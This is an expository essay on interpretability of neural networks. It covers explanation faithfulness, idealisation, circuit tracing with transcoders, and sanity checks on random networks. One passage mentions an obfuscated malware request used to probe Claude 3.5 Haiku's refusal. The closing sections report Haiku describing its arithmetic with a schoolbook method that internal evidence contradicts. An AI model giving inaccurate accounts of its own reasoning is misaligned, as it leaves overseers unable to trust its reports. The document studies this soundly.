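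The remark that a map is not the territory comes from the Polish-American writer Alfred Korzybski, who made it in a 1931 paper and repeated it in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). He added that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to that of the territory. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, retells a legend that traces the remark to the First World War, when a machine gun missing from the map supposedly killed soldiers under Korzybski's command.

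Together, the stories and the remark imply that a map can't be both complete and useful. A file of a network's weights is a perfect copy of the network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network gave a certain answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a full record of a network's calculations for one input is a formal proof that the network gives the output it does. Every network has explanations of this kind, but they are rarely concise or illuminating, so an explanation has to omit something to help people.

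A complete description of a very small network can be helpful, as with the three formulas of the XOR network. For larger networks, what the explanation omits matters. Demichelis concludes from Borges's story that an explanation must contain less information than the model it explains. This is right about the network as a whole, but a short explanation can still describe one behaviour completely. If a network computes ten-bit parity perfectly, the eight-character rule `sum(x)%2` gives all 1,024 of its outputs, even though it omits the weights and activations.

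### Omission, distortion and mistaken parts

Like a map, an explanation can mislead in several ways, one of which is *omission*. "When x2 is 0, the output equals x1" is true of the XOR network, but it covers only two of the four rows of its truth table. An omission is harmless if readers know what the explanation leaves out, but dangerous if they assume that nothing is there, as they might with a blank area on a map.

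A map can also *distort* what it shows. On Mercator's map of the world, Greenland looks about as large as Africa, which is really 14 times larger. A distorted explanation likewise gives wrong answers about the network. For example, if we fit a weighted sum plus a constant to the four outputs of the XOR network, the closest fit gives both inputs a weight of 0 and always predicts 0.5. Someone who read the weights as measures of importance would conclude that neither input matters, although changing either one always changes the output.

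People can also *mistake parts of the map for parts of the territory*. Maps show the equator as a line, but there is no such line on the ground. The explanation of the XOR network with two separate checks gives the right output in every row, yet the hidden layer contains no check for "x1 is on alone". An engineer may not notice this fault until they try to change the part and cannot find it. The variable "entails" in the language model BERT was a similar case, because BERT had stored the two words and not the relation between them.

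The field's vocabulary makes this mistake easy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture, and for something inside the network, such as a unit or a direction in its activations. Philosophers call the internal thing the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. In the XOR network, h2 is a vehicle and "both inputs are on" is its content. Finding that a network responds differently to curves does not show which vehicle, if any, represents them.

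Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions for a real representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The unit h2 meets all three. It is above 0 only when both inputs are on, and the output depends on it. If we copy its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), the output falls from 1 to −1. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and the rest as 0, the network now gives the answer for two active inputs. The idle unit h3 fails the second condition because it carries information about x1 that the network doesn't use. The check for "x1 is on alone" fails the first, since the original hidden layer is in the same state whichever single input is on.

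### Whether an explanation must be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare should use models that are interpretable from the start rather than rely on explanations of opaque ones. One of Rudin's reasons is that a separate explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere.

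1. A separate explanation either agrees with the model on every input or disagrees with it on some.
2. If it agreed on every input, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
3. People build a separate explanation because they do need the original, which does something that the simpler explanation can't fully reproduce.
4. The explanation therefore disagrees with the model on some inputs, and is wrong about it there.

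LIME fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs around one input. Its inventors had also conceded, in a passage that Demichelis quotes, that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful "unless it is the complete description of the model itself".

If an explanation matches a model's decisions for 90% of people, it is wrong about one person in ten. We can find those people by running the model and the explanation on the same cases and comparing the outputs, but this comparison will not reveal cases where the two reach the same decision for different reasons.

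The second step is true only if "being the model" means giving the same outputs. The two accounts of the XOR network agree on all four inputs, but they are different calculations. If matching outputs is enough, `sum(x)%2` is the model for anyone with a perfect parity network, and Rudin can reply that they should discard the network and keep the rule. That seems right if they only want the outputs.

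However, Rudin's argument covers only explanations that give an output for every input, such as a simple decision tree trained to copy the network. It does not show that every explanation contains an error. The statement "h2 stays at zero unless both inputs are on" and a proof that a network is right on at least 95% of its inputs are both true of the networks they describe without being copies of them. They leave out much of what those networks do, but they contain no errors.

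The advice to use interpretable models also depends on whether good ones exist. Fleisher (2022) reports in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that Rudin considers decision trees and linear models about as accurate as deep networks for many purposes. But many developers think deep networks have a clear advantage in tasks such as translation and image recognition. For those tasks, following Rudin's advice may mean accepting a less accurate system.

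### False models that help

Others accept that stand-in models are false but deny that this is a serious objection. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that scientific models have never had to be strictly true. Scientists distort things on purpose, a practice philosophers call *idealisation*.

The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum is an example:

period = 2π × √(length / gravitational acceleration)

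The formula for a pendulum's period assumes that the string weighs nothing, that there is no air and that the swings are tiny, none of which is true of a real pendulum. The last assumption makes the calculated period about 0.2% too short for a swing of 10 degrees to each side, and about 15% too short for a swing of 90 degrees. Yet the formula shows that a longer pendulum swings more slowly and that the weight of the bob makes no difference.

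Fleisher uses idealisation to answer what he calls the *rationalisation objection* to methods such as LIME. The objection is that the explaining model uses a different algorithm from the original and sometimes gives different predictions, so it can only supply a plausible story about why the original produces its outputs. Fleisher replies that explaining models are idealised scientific models of other models, and a formula that describes a pendulum doesn't work the way the pendulum does either. He concludes that an explaining model can give us adequate understanding without using a similar algorithm or matching every prediction of the original.

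*Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) describes two philosophers' accounts of how falsehoods can help us understand things. Catherine Elgin gives the example of drawing a smooth curve that passes near the data points but not through them. By treating the scatter as noise, we notice a pattern we would otherwise have missed. Angela Potochnik argues that so many causal patterns overlap in nature that people can grasp one only by pretending others are absent. Which pattern they should isolate depends on what they want to find out.

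This defence works better for some explanations of networks than for others. If the XOR network's inputs are non-negative and add up to less than 1, its output is x1 + x2. If they add up to more than 1, it is 2 − x1 − x2. A method like LIME would find weights of 1 and 1 around the input (0.2, 0.3), and −1 and −1 around (0.9, 0.8). Each pair of weights is correct in its region and has the wrong sign in the other. Like the pendulum formula, each is a good explanation within limits we can state.

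The weighted sum fitted to all four rows can't be defended this way, because it is wrong about which inputs matter, and that is what its reader wants to know. Physicists can ignore the angle of a small swing because they can calculate how little difference it makes. A loan applicant who receives a list of weights usually can't calculate how much its distortions matter. Fleisher's reply removes the objection in principle, but someone still has to show, for each method and question, that the distortions are harmless. Sullivan therefore wants researchers to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

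### Whether understanding requires truth

The philosopher Kareem Khalifa disagrees with Elgin and Potochnik. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), he defends the *factive* view, on which understanding depends on true beliefs. Chirimuuta reports that he accounts for successful idealisations in two ways. A false explanation may be approximately true, or it may contain a true part that does all the explaining. The pendulum formula is nearly right for small swings, and it correctly implies that the bob's weight makes no difference. The false assumptions only make the calculation easier.

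Chirimuuta defends the opposite view with a case from neuroscience. For almost three decades, researchers who wanted to read intended movements from the motor cortex used a very simple model. It assumes that each cell's firing rate falls off as a cosine as the movement turns away from the cell's preferred direction, and that the cells' preferred directions are evenly spread. Scientists now believe that both assumptions are false.

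Artificial neural networks predict the activity of brain cells far better than such simple models do, but Chirimuuta argues that scientists understand less from them. She uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without exact calculation. Scientists can do this with a cosine function. Even if someone wrote down the whole function that an artificial network had learned, it would have too many terms for anyone to see what changing one would do. If understanding came from true beliefs, she argues, knowing the more accurate function should increase it.

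She rejects both of Khalifa's solutions. A straight line can approximate any curve, so "approximately true" means little without an agreed margin of error. Neuroscientists had also already found the linear models too inaccurate for their purposes. She doubts, too, that the simple models contain a true part of the right kind, because they describe averages over repeated movements. The brain does not average its activity across repetitions, and the variation between them may matter for how it works. The regularity the models describe is therefore partly a product of how scientists process their data, although the data constrain it. She calls such a regularity an *ideal pattern*.

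Explanations of artificial networks can describe ideal patterns too. The 87% faithfulness of the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 is an average over many sentences, and the results for single sentences varied widely. The model never computes an average over sentences. But Khalifa could reply that the average is a fact about the model, and that reporting it as an average is not false. It would be false to claim that the circuit accounts for 87% of the result on each sentence.

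Researchers can often make a false explanation true by stating its range and tolerated error, which also supplies the margin that Chirimuuta finds missing. Chirimuuta and Khalifa would still disagree about a person who believes the simple version without qualification. Chirimuuta can say that this person understands the network to some extent, while Khalifa would credit only the true beliefs. For someone who has to rely on the explanation, knowing which questions it answers correctly is more important than settling this disagreement.

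### In the network or in the user

People have to make maps, and they can make many good ones of the same country. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that explanations of neural networks can instead be found in the networks themselves. On their *explanatory view*, a network that does well on new data must have learned some of the regularities in its training data, so its internal structure already contains an explanation of its behaviour. They call the ideal version of this explanation an *ur-explanation*, and say that researchers should extract it rather than invent one that fits. They accept that it may be uninteresting where a network has merely memorised answers.

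Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this view with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *no miracles argument*. Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They apply the argument twice. First, networks predict new cases so well that their representations probably correspond to things in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations behave as representations under interventions, the explanation probably matches the ur-explanation.

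Critics of Putnam's argument point to successful theories about things that don't exist, such as the fluid that physicists once identified with heat. The second application has a further problem, because success is weak evidence for any one explanation when many can succeed. In one small XOR network, two different algorithms had perfect placements under every swap. The no miracles argument may show that a successful explanation has captured something about a network, but it gives little support to the claim that there is only one ur-explanation.

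The explanatory view leads Ayonrinde and Jaburi to a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability. Explanations must concern the model itself, refer to real things, trace causes step by step and be open to refutation. The claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it describes a chain of causes, but it fails as an explanation because the aether isn't real. Idealised explanations can fail for the same reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still think other kinds of interpretability can be useful.

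Other philosophers start from the person who wants to understand. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or decision understandable to the people it concerns, so researchers need an account of what understanding is. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding in terms of human abilities. On this approach, we should ask what an explanation enables a person to do.

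Williams and colleagues add that a network may have no single correct division into parts. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither level is more real than the other. They conclude that researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it matches the network's "real" structure.

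The two sides are closer than this suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what they want to do. They also point out that every method relies on assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that the network stores features along straight directions and that few are active at once. Williams and colleagues can't ignore the network's structure, because it determines whether an intervention will work. With the idle unit h3 added, the explanation with two checks passed all the swaps that moved whole coordinates but wrongly predicted the effect of changing h3 alone.

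An explanation is faithful if it describes the network accurately, and helpful if it suits the reader's needs. A walker and a pilot need different maps of the same mountain, but both maps must put the summit in the right place.

### The bet on human understanding

Even if every network contains an ur-explanation, people may be unable to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people don't yet have from concepts they could never learn, which they call *alien concepts*. If a network's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, a researcher could find the right part of the network and still be unable to explain what it represents.

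Their *principle of explanatory optimism* is the conjecture that this will not happen. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. They might need a lot of time, memory aids and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect such an explanation to be fairly short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters and does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Finding it could still take a lot of work.

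They compare the idea to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds capable of explanation are universal in a similar way, so that any of them can understand any other. This is a weaker claim than saying that people and networks will come to use the same concepts, because it requires only that people could learn the network's concepts.

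Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave arguments for the conjecture to later work and do not define the complexity class. Until someone defines it, no discovery can refute the strong principle, since a defender could place any incomprehensible network in a different class. The weak principle also needs a way to measure "most" of a network's behaviour.

If the weak principle is false, they say, researchers who hope to make AI safer by understanding it should consider working on something else. If the strong principle is true, people can eventually learn anything machines discover.

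### From the network to the world

A network is itself a kind of map. A classifier that recognises cats models how the pixels of a picture relate to the presence of a cat, so an explanation of the classifier is a map of a map. Even with a perfect explanation, we may still not know how the network is linked to the world.

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when scientists try to learn about a phenomenon from a model, a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon is usually a greater obstacle than the model's complexity. She calls this problem *link uncertainty*. On her view, an opaque model can help scientists understand a phenomenon if other evidence supports the link, and without such evidence even a transparent model may fail to help.

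The model that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows the difference. Someone could follow every step by which it gave patients with asthma a low risk and still not learn that their treatment was the reason. That information was not in the model and would have to come from the hospitals. The case also limits the first use of the no miracles argument. The model succeeded because it relied on a real regularity, but a hospital deciding whom to treat first would need a different one.

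Demichelis mentions an image classifier that used snow to identify wolves, because the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow. An explanation that highlights the snow can expose this mistake, but only to a person who knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. If nobody knew what distinguishes wolves from other animals, the same explanation might look like a discovery.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that biologists will learn about proteins by interpreting networks trained on protein data. Sullivan's argument suggests that a rule researchers extract from such a network is only a hypothesis about proteins, which someone still has to test on proteins.

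Fleisher points out that certainty about the link would not remove all opacity, because the properties a network tracks may be too complicated to mean much to a person. In the continuing debate about Sullivan's view, *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its causes.

### Where the comparison with maps fails

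A network is a file, so researchers can copy it easily, rerun it and alter it at will, which they can't do with a country like France. A full-scale copy, useless to the empire in Borges's story, is therefore useful here for experiments, though not as a map.

A network can sometimes serve as its own map, like the country in Carroll's joke. If we want to know what it will output for a particular input, or after a particular change, we can run it. We need an explanation when a question covers more inputs than we can run, or when we want to know why the network behaves as it does.

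An explanation also differs from a map in that we can sometimes test it by substituting it for what it describes. If it is precise enough to run as a program, we can remove the part of the network that it describes and put the program in its place. Suppose we replace h2 in the XOR network with a line of code that gives 1 if both inputs are above 0, and 0 otherwise. All four rows of the original table stay the same. With inputs of 2 and 2, however, h2 would have been 3, and the replacement changes the output from −2 to 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some published explanations noticeably change a network's performance when researchers substitute them in this way.

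Researchers can therefore measure an explanation's errors exactly on any input they try, although they can rarely try every input. They usually copy only the model, but people use a larger system. A chatbot also includes software that chooses among the probable next words, and it may use search engines or other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that an explanation of the model may not explain what such a system does. To repeat an agent's run exactly, researchers would also need every web page as the agent found it.

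## How large the gap is in practice

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used an Anthropic method, also called *circuit tracing*, to explain language models. They replaced much of a model with more readable parts, traced how those parts produced particular outputs, and described the results in words. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They also measured many of the errors they introduced, so their work gives an unusually detailed picture of how far an explanation can differ from the network it explains.

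### From the network to a replacement model

A language model alternates attention heads with blocks of ordinary units, which process the information at each position in the text. Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the blocks with a *transcoder* and left the attention heads unchanged. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives.

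In a *cross-layer* transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. If a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, the predicted output of the block at layer l is

ŷ(l) = D(1→l)·a(1) + D(2→l)·a(2) + … + D(l→l)·a(l)

where each D is a table of learned weights. Training rewards a small squared error between this prediction and the block's real output, and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on each token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 of them active, and an error of 21.7%.

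The *replacement model* is the original model with the transcoder in place of its blocks. For the research model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so features in later layers receive activations unlike any in their training.

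### What the error terms hold

To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for that prompt. They fix the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its activations at their values from the original run. At every layer and position, they also add an *error term*, the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly.

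The local model matches the original network on the given input however bad the transcoder is, even if it has no features, because the error terms make up the difference. Suppose a transcoder for the XOR network gives h2 the value 0.8 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. On (1, 1), an error term of 0.2 restores h2 to its correct value of 1, so the output is also correct. If we keep that error term and change the input to (1, 0), h2 is 0.2 instead of 0, and the output is 0.6 instead of 1. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose local models behave identically to the originals only on the given input.

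The local model yields an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Each edge shows how much one node adds to another, calculated as the first node's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what caused them.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that matter more to the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. For the same prompt, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each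 layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

The second score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, 64% of the influence is traceable after two steps and 41% after four. Cross-layer features shorten the paths, which probably accounts for much of their advantage. On another example prompt, they reduced the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

Sometimes the errors hide almost all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training text, but people often want explanations of how a model handles unusual prompts.

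Later transcoders have had scores in a similar range or higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) found on 100 prompts that choosing the active features across all layers together, instead of choosing a fixed number per layer, raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902. The models and prompts differ between these papers, so we can't tell from these scores whether the gap has narrowed since 2025. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a less favourable case with circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. The circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

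### From the graph to a story

A full attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. The table shows the effect of pruning on the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group". Pruned nodes count as errors in the table.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
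| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

People then label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and combine similar ones into groups. For a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", they grouped three features that respond to "Digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered. Finally, they draw a diagram of the main groups and describe it in a few paragraphs.

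Nobody has scored these last steps. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their diagrams account for, because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". The labels can also be too broad. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" must stand for something narrower.

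The scores also leave out the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. These missing steps create no error nodes, so a graph can score well without them.

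In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Checking the graph on the original network

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of the features for each word, which weakened the features for saying that word's initial.

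In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared its effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. In another test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

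Some of the successful tests are less informative than they look. If a graph shows feature A exciting B, which excites C, changing A is almost certain to change B, because the link between A and B is fixed arithmetic once the attention patterns are frozen, so only the effect on C tests the graph. The researchers usually chose the range of layers in which a change had the largest effect, and they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to alter the output. These experiments support claims about which groups of features promote which others, but they are much weaker evidence about the size of the effects.

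### The same outputs by a different route

A replacement can also be accurate on ordinary text and still work differently from the network. Ameisen and colleagues use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for the extent to which the two respond alike to changes. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows how the difference can arise in a network that takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. Two units per number are enough:

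|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A transcoder trained on random lists finds these units. Olah then made about 5% of the training examples the same list, p, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional feature for this list:

output = p × max(0, λ·(x1 + x2 + x3) − b)

where λ and b are constants. The feature saves activity, because the transcoder can now handle p with one active feature instead of three. But the network has no special treatment for p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network did not.

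Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the feature correctly gives 1 in each of the first three places. If we lower the third input to 0.5, the network's first three outputs are 1, 1 and 0.5, while this feature alone gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Someone who relied on the feature would wrongly conclude that the third input affects the first two outputs.

The difference shows up in the *Jacobian*, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. When Olah penalised the transcoder for differences between its Jacobian and the network's, the feature for p disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable when units represent several features at once.

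Cross-layer transcoders can depart from the network in another way, by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a network built by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

from four inputs. Its first layer computes the two XORs and its second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly with no active features in the second. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. In the network itself, cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered both steps.

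The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because an active feature can write to additional layers with little added penalty. The penalty for writing equally strongly to four layers is only about twice the penalty for writing to one. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders showed no such pattern.

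The two kinds of transcoder can also give different explanations of a real model. Gemma-2-2B continues a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". With separate transcoders, the researchers found general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with features for words about selling. With a cross-layer transcoder, they found mostly direct links from the words of the licence, as if the model had memorised it. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. This suggests that the model uses a general mechanism, but nobody knows the correct explanation, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be right.

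In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested what transcoders add beyond a model's own units. They kept only the most active units in Gemma 3 4B's MLP blocks and trained a linear correction to the blocks' outputs. These sparsified blocks preserved the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the blocks' outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have no effect on the model's predictions.

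Many transcoder features were near-copies of single units. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, about 94% of these copies had a close match when training was repeated with a different random seed, compared with roughly 9% of the other features. The copies also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobians and the model's. The other features may still be useful, since transcoders represented particular two-word phrases much better than units did. But if a second training run produces different features, it is hard to argue that either set is the one the network uses.

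### Explanations that fail on other data

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes an early example of a misleading explanation. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated a given unit in BERT might share an obvious theme, which suggested that the unit represented that theme. In another dataset, the same unit's top sentences could share a different theme. One reason was that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English, so a few sentences from it may have something in common that has little to do with the unit.

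Researchers have since turned to learned features and to examples from a unit's whole range of activations, but the choice of examples still matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski found Gemma's units about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they used only the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when they sampled from the whole range.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as completing sequences of balanced brackets, then simplified the models' internal states, for example by keeping only a few directions or merging similar states. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on new ones. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better. In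 both cases, a researcher who studied only the simplified version would have been wrong about the original.

Circuit tracing carries the same risk. Ameisen and colleagues note that a transcoder could have no error on its training text and still compute a different function on other text. Error nodes made the failure visible in the scrambled malware request, but they would not reveal a transcoder that produces the right activations through a computation the network doesn't use.

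### Plausible findings in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many places, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to look significant by chance.

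Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem. They passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated significantly, at the usual 5% threshold, with whether the review was positive. A probe also predicted whether the review was positive better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

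Chance could explain some of the correlations, but probably not the probe's success. Random weights transform the words of a review but preserve enough information for the probe to distinguish "wonderful" from "awful". The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to work out the sentiment.

Other methods give similar results. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised a model's weights and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers and found apparently interpretable features. Flexible alignment maps can also fit untrained models. A feature that responds to one particular word may correctly describe an untrained network, because the word is in the network's input. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence about what a network learned in training.

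In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing what the model knows, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. One of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal, because its features could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting directions. Even so, the usual scores barely distinguished it from an autoencoder free to learn any directions.

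Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Under realistic conditions, where some features were much more common than others, the reconstructions from four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

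As a simple first remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights. As with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, the important measure is how much better the real case does. If there were no real difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of 99 random copies. When the researchers applied such a test to probing, some false findings disappeared and other effects became much smaller.

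They consider this a very low bar, and it would not catch a transcoder that takes the wrong route through a trained network. Their broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error:

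average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the measure of error. The problem is *identifiable* if only one explanation has the lowest average, apart from differences that don't matter, such as the names of variables. For the XOR network with the idle unit h3, for instance, asking what happens when we change h3 alone separates two explanations that the ordinary inputs cannot.

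Méloux and colleagues argue that most of the common interpretability problems are not identifiable, so researchers should report the range of explanations that fit, or assign probabilities to them, instead of presenting just one. They describe their framework as tentative. It leaves researchers to choose which questions to ask, but makes that choice visible to anyone who disagrees with it.

### A model's account of its own addition

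A language model can also describe how it reached an answer. In the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and explain its method. It correctly answered 95 and said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

The attribution graph for this sum has a different structure. One path computes the last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that promotes sums ending in 5. Parallel paths estimate the sum at around 92. If that estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only possible sum ending in 5 is 95.

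The model needs the feature for 6 and 9 as an intermediate step for the same reason that the XOR network needs a hidden layer. A feature that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold can't recognise "the sum is 5" directly. If it responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its input totals for the first two cases add up to the same amount as its input totals for the other two.

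Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened but the estimate of around 92 stayed mostly intact. This is evidence against the school method, in which the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones digits. The model's answer changed to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. This answer doesn't distinguish the two accounts, since the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, and the researchers advise against reading too much into these numbers.

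A more decisive test would be to replace the final 9 with a 0 in the last-digit path only. The school method would then give 86, while the parallel paths should give 96, the closest number to 92 that ends in 6.

The mismatch suggests that a model can learn to describe arithmetic from what people write while learning to do it in another way. But the graph is also an explanation, so comparing it with Claude's account is not a direct comparison between the truth and a false account. The graph comes from a replacement model with error terms and fixed attention patterns, and the researchers traced the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", not the conversation in which Claude explained itself. Their labels could also be wrong. Based on ordinary text, they first thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, and they corrected this only because they could check it on all 10,000 sums of two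 numbers below 100.

Independent evidence supports the general picture. Ameisen and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the units of other language models and also found parallel rules of thumb for the size and last digits of a sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark, starting from how models represent numbers, described the calculation as a set of clocks that each track a remainder. These accounts differ in detail, but none involves carrying a 1. The evidence against Claude's description is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative, though we can't tell from a single sum how often such descriptions are wrong.

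## Choosing between the standards

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59 describes carrying the 1. Anyone who believed this account would correctly predict the model's answer, 95, so it passes a prediction test for this sum. But experiments inside the model are evidence against it. An explanation can therefore predict an output without identifying what caused it.

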